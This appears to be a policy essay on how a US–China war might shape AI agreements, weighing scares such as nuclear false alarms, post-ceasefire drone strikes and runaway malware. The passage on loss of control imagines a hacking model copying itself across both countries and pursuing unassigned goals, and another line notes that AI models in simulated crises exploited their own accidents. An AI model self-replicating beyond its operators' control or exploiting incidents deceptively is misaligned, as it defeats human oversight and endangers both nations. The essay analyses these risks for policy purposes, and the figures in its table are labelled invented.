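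Suspicion alone has already helped the US and China agree on AI and nuclear weapons. According to Brookings, serious defence officials in each country once believed that the other was putting AI in control of its nuclear weapons, or close to it. A few years later, the two presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use them. A false warning from an AI system during a war would make that fear much more concrete.

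An attack by autonomous weapons after a ceasefire might also make agreement more likely, partly because the failure is easy to imagine. Drones like Ukraine's can attack without a link to the pilot, but then they can't receive an order to stop. If several of them sank a ship the day after a ceasefire, both governments would have a reason to explain the attack quickly, since neither would want the war to restart by mistake. A strike on a neutral ship would also be hard to hide because its owners would complain.

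The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 offers an encouraging precedent. Both navies laid mines off the Chinese coast, and some broke loose and went on sinking boats after the war ended. At the Hague peace conference of 1907, China's delegate said that the mines had killed five or six hundred Chinese civilians. The conference adopted a convention under which drifting mines had to become harmless within an hour of leaving their owner's control, and countries had to help clear their mines after a war. Similar rules could require drones to switch off after a set time or stay out of agreed areas. But the 1907 convention was weakly worded, and Russia did not sign it.

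A scare in which the two sides' AI systems escalate against each other would be more confusing. Jiang describes how one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake that response for an attack and retaliate. Each side would see from its records that its own system was reacting to the enemy, so neither would think it had started the exchange.

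Stock markets had a comparable accident on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped to drive American share prices down by about 9% and back up again, mostly within half an hour. Regulators introduced automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares five weeks later, well before they published a full explanation, which took nearly five months even though they could see every trade. The United States and China could likewise agree that certain automated systems must stop and wait for a human after a burst of exchanges, without first settling who was to blame. This would be harder than pausing a stock market, because no regulator has authority over both countries and a side that pauses in a war may lose something it can't get back.

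Malware that spread back to its maker's country would hurt both sides and soon become public. NotPetya did both but led to no agreement, because Russia would not admit releasing it. AI could make such an accident worse by letting malware find new weaknesses as it spread. The country that released the malware could still warn the enemy, or publish a way to stop it, without discussing the original attack. During a war, however, that country might accept some damage at home as long as the enemy suffered more. The most plausible result is a duty to give warning when an attack spreads to hospitals or banks in other countries.

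Loss of control is the only scare on the list that bears directly on the top of the ladder. It means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop it. Suppose that an American agency uses a frontier model to break into Chinese networks, and that the model copies itself onto computers in both countries and uses them for purposes nobody gave it. Both governments would then have reason to stop the model, at least for a while. They could exchange technical details to help find the copies, and perhaps agree afterwards on how to test models before using them in such operations.

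This scare would also be the hardest to believe, because a government that wanted to attack without taking responsibility would say that its model had escaped. Damage in the maker's own country would make the claim more credible, as would earlier conversations about the danger. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, describe travelling to China two weeks before the May summit to put the American case about loss of control to Chinese counterparts. A Chinese official who had heard the argument in peacetime might take it more seriously in a war.

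A successful, deliberate AI attack would probably do the most harm to the chances of agreement. The winner would have no reason to give up a weapon that worked, and the loser would want one too. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and cited AI-directed strikes in the war with Iran. China was only watching that war, and its leaders would be even keener to catch up if such strikes had sunk Chinese ships.

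The main counterexample is poison gas. Both sides used it deliberately in the First World War, and in 1925 governments signed a protocol that banned its use. But gas had horrified people without winning the war for either side, the protocol came seven years after the fighting ended, and it included no inspections. A Taiwan war might similarly lead to a ban on some particularly hated use of AI, but that ban would not restrict the development of frontier models.

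### Worked example: scares that help and scares that hurt

A war may or may not produce a helpful scare, and it may produce a harmful one. To see whether it makes an agreement more likely, we have to combine these possibilities and compare the result with continued peace. Let *h* be the chance that a helpful scare dominates people's memory of AI in the war, and *x* the chance that a harmful one does. The chance of an agreement after the war is then

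h × P(agreement after a helpful scare) + x × P(agreement after a harmful scare) + (1 − h − x) × P(agreement after neither).

The numbers in the table are invented and cover the first five years after the war, or the same years without one. The first two columns concern a duty to report AI incidents, one assuming that the peacetime talks are going well and the other that they are not. The third concerns verified limits on frontier models, for which only a loss of control would count as a helpful scare.

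| | Notification, talks going well | Notification, talks going badly | Verified limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a helpful scare | 15% | 15% | 2% |
| Chance of a harmful scare | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Chance of neither | 50% | 50% | 63% |
| Agreement after a helpful scare | 50% | 40% | 15% |
| Agreement after a harmful scare | 5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Agreement after neither | 15% | 5% | 1% |
| Agreement after the war, overall | 17% | 9% | 1.1% |
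| Agreement without the war | 30% | 10% | 3% |

In the first column, a helpful scare raises the chance of an agreement to 50%, well above the peacetime level. But it happens in only 15% of wars, and the other wars reduce the chance by enough to outweigh that gain. If the chance of a harmful scare stayed at 35%, the chance of a helpful one would have to reach 53% for war to make an agreement more likely. In the second column, where peacetime talks were achieving little, 17% would be enough. In the third, it would take about 16%, eight times the assumed figure.

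These examples may overstate how much a war would improve the chances of agreement. Both sides would certainly try to use AI in successful attacks, so 35% could be a low estimate for the harmful scares. The peacetime figures already include the chance of an accident without a war, and an accident might do more to encourage agreement if the two governments were still talking than if they were enemies.

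The easiest ways to change the result in favor of the crisis-as-catalyst thesis are to lower the peacetime figure or raise the chance of a helpful scare. Raising that chance would be reasonable for a short war with a nuclear false alarm that both governments knew about. It would be hard to justify for a long war, because each additional month would bring more successful attacks.

### Secrecy, deception and building faster

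Governments would certainly try to keep an AI failure secret in a war, but they could not easily hide a sunken neutral ship or malware spreading across the world. They could also tell the enemy about a failure without telling the public. Robert Kennedy's promise to remove American missiles from Turkey stayed secret for years, and it still helped to end the Cuban missile crisis. But a secret warning creates no public pressure for an agreement, so reaching one would depend on the few officials who know about the failure, and they may soon leave office.

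A more serious problem is that each side would suspect the other of lying. In Payne's simulated crises, some AI models even tried to take advantage of their own accidents. A real government could make its explanation more believable by doing something an attacker would not, such as warning the enemy before the harm arrived, switching off its other weapons of that type, or helping to rescue survivors. Speed would also matter. Jiang's proposed hotline would let a government report that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. It could send the last of these reports within minutes, before it knew what had happened.

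None of this would work if the enemy had already decided to retaliate, or if the accident helped the side that caused it. A drone that sank an aircraft carrier by mistake, for example, would be very hard to explain.

The strongest reason to doubt that a scare would lead to limits on frontier models is that both governments could respond by building faster. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the American government after the development of an AGI. Those who thought the first country to have one would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant cutting short the government's usual procedures. People in a war would be even more likely to think this way.

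Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. Their argument is most convincing if leaders see unrestrained competition as a disaster for everyone, as in the game of chicken. But leaders who expected another war could again face a prisoner's dilemma, and would then press ahead whatever the other side did.

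This objection applies much less to more modest agreements, because a government can build faster and still report its accidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the incident channel would neither restrain American or Chinese innovation nor change the balance of AI power. It also has no enforcement or verification. Even a government determined to win the race would therefore have little reason to refuse it.

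### What officials could prepare beforehand

Almost every helpful outcome described here depends on work done before the scare. A RAND proposal from May 2026, summarised in Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), starts from the premise that the United States benefits from keeping open the option of future cooperation with China. That premise also makes sense in a war, because officials can prepare to talk to an enemy without deciding whether they will. In a newsletter about the race to AGI, RAND also says its researchers think that US–China cooperation "will not emerge organically" and that the diplomacy should begin right away.

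The simplest preparation would be to write down what the incident channel is for. The two governments could agree on a short list of events for it to cover, a standard form for the first message, and a rule that the duty to warn continues if they go to war. They could also test the channel constantly, as American and Soviet operators did by exchanging hourly messages on the hotline. Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words for very different amounts of automation. Neither government has publicly endorsed his and Sisson's proposals.

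Officials could also draft terms for a limit on frontier models, in case a loss of control suddenly made both governments want one. Finke suggests a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. A country could leave early because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on how quickly someone outside the agreement could build a large data centre, since the fastest so far took about four months.

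An easy exit makes an agreement less frightening to sign, which would matter a great deal to governments that had just fought, but it also makes the agreement less reassuring. If each side could leave in four months, each would have to prepare for the other to do so. Under the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons, a member that tries to leave while fighting a war stays bound until the war ends. No country with nuclear weapons has joined that treaty, so it is doubtful that Washington or Beijing would accept such a clause.

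Finke also considers whether to relax a limit after a period without AI accidents, and warns that someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause accidents on purpose. An agreement written in response to a wartime scare would have the same weakness, because a country behind in AI might be tempted to cause another accident if that would extend the limit.

Even well-drafted terms need people who can apply them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both countries, the organisations with authority lack the expertise to test AI models, which is held by organisations without authority. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the most government staff evaluating frontier models, but it cannot stop a company from releasing one. The White House pushed out its new head after four days in April 2026, and in June officials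 reportedly told it to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. China relies on a network of institutes that does not test models itself, although several of its members do.

Asia Society argues that when leaders endorse a dialogue without capable agencies behind it, they get "a channel rather than a process". Its example is the 2024 Geneva talks, which were run by generalist diplomats and White House staff and did not survive the change of president. The Department of Energy may be a better partner for a longer-lasting dialogue, because its nuclear weapons agency has run classified tests of frontier models since 2024. Those tests check whether a model could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon, and neither Washington nor Beijing wants such weapons to spread.

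In a war, this gap between expertise and authority could matter within hours. Suppose Beijing used the incident channel to report that an AI system had attacked an American power station without orders. Someone in Washington would have to judge whether the technical details were plausible and then persuade the military to hold its fire. The people who could do these two jobs now work in different agencies, and none of them is clearly in charge.
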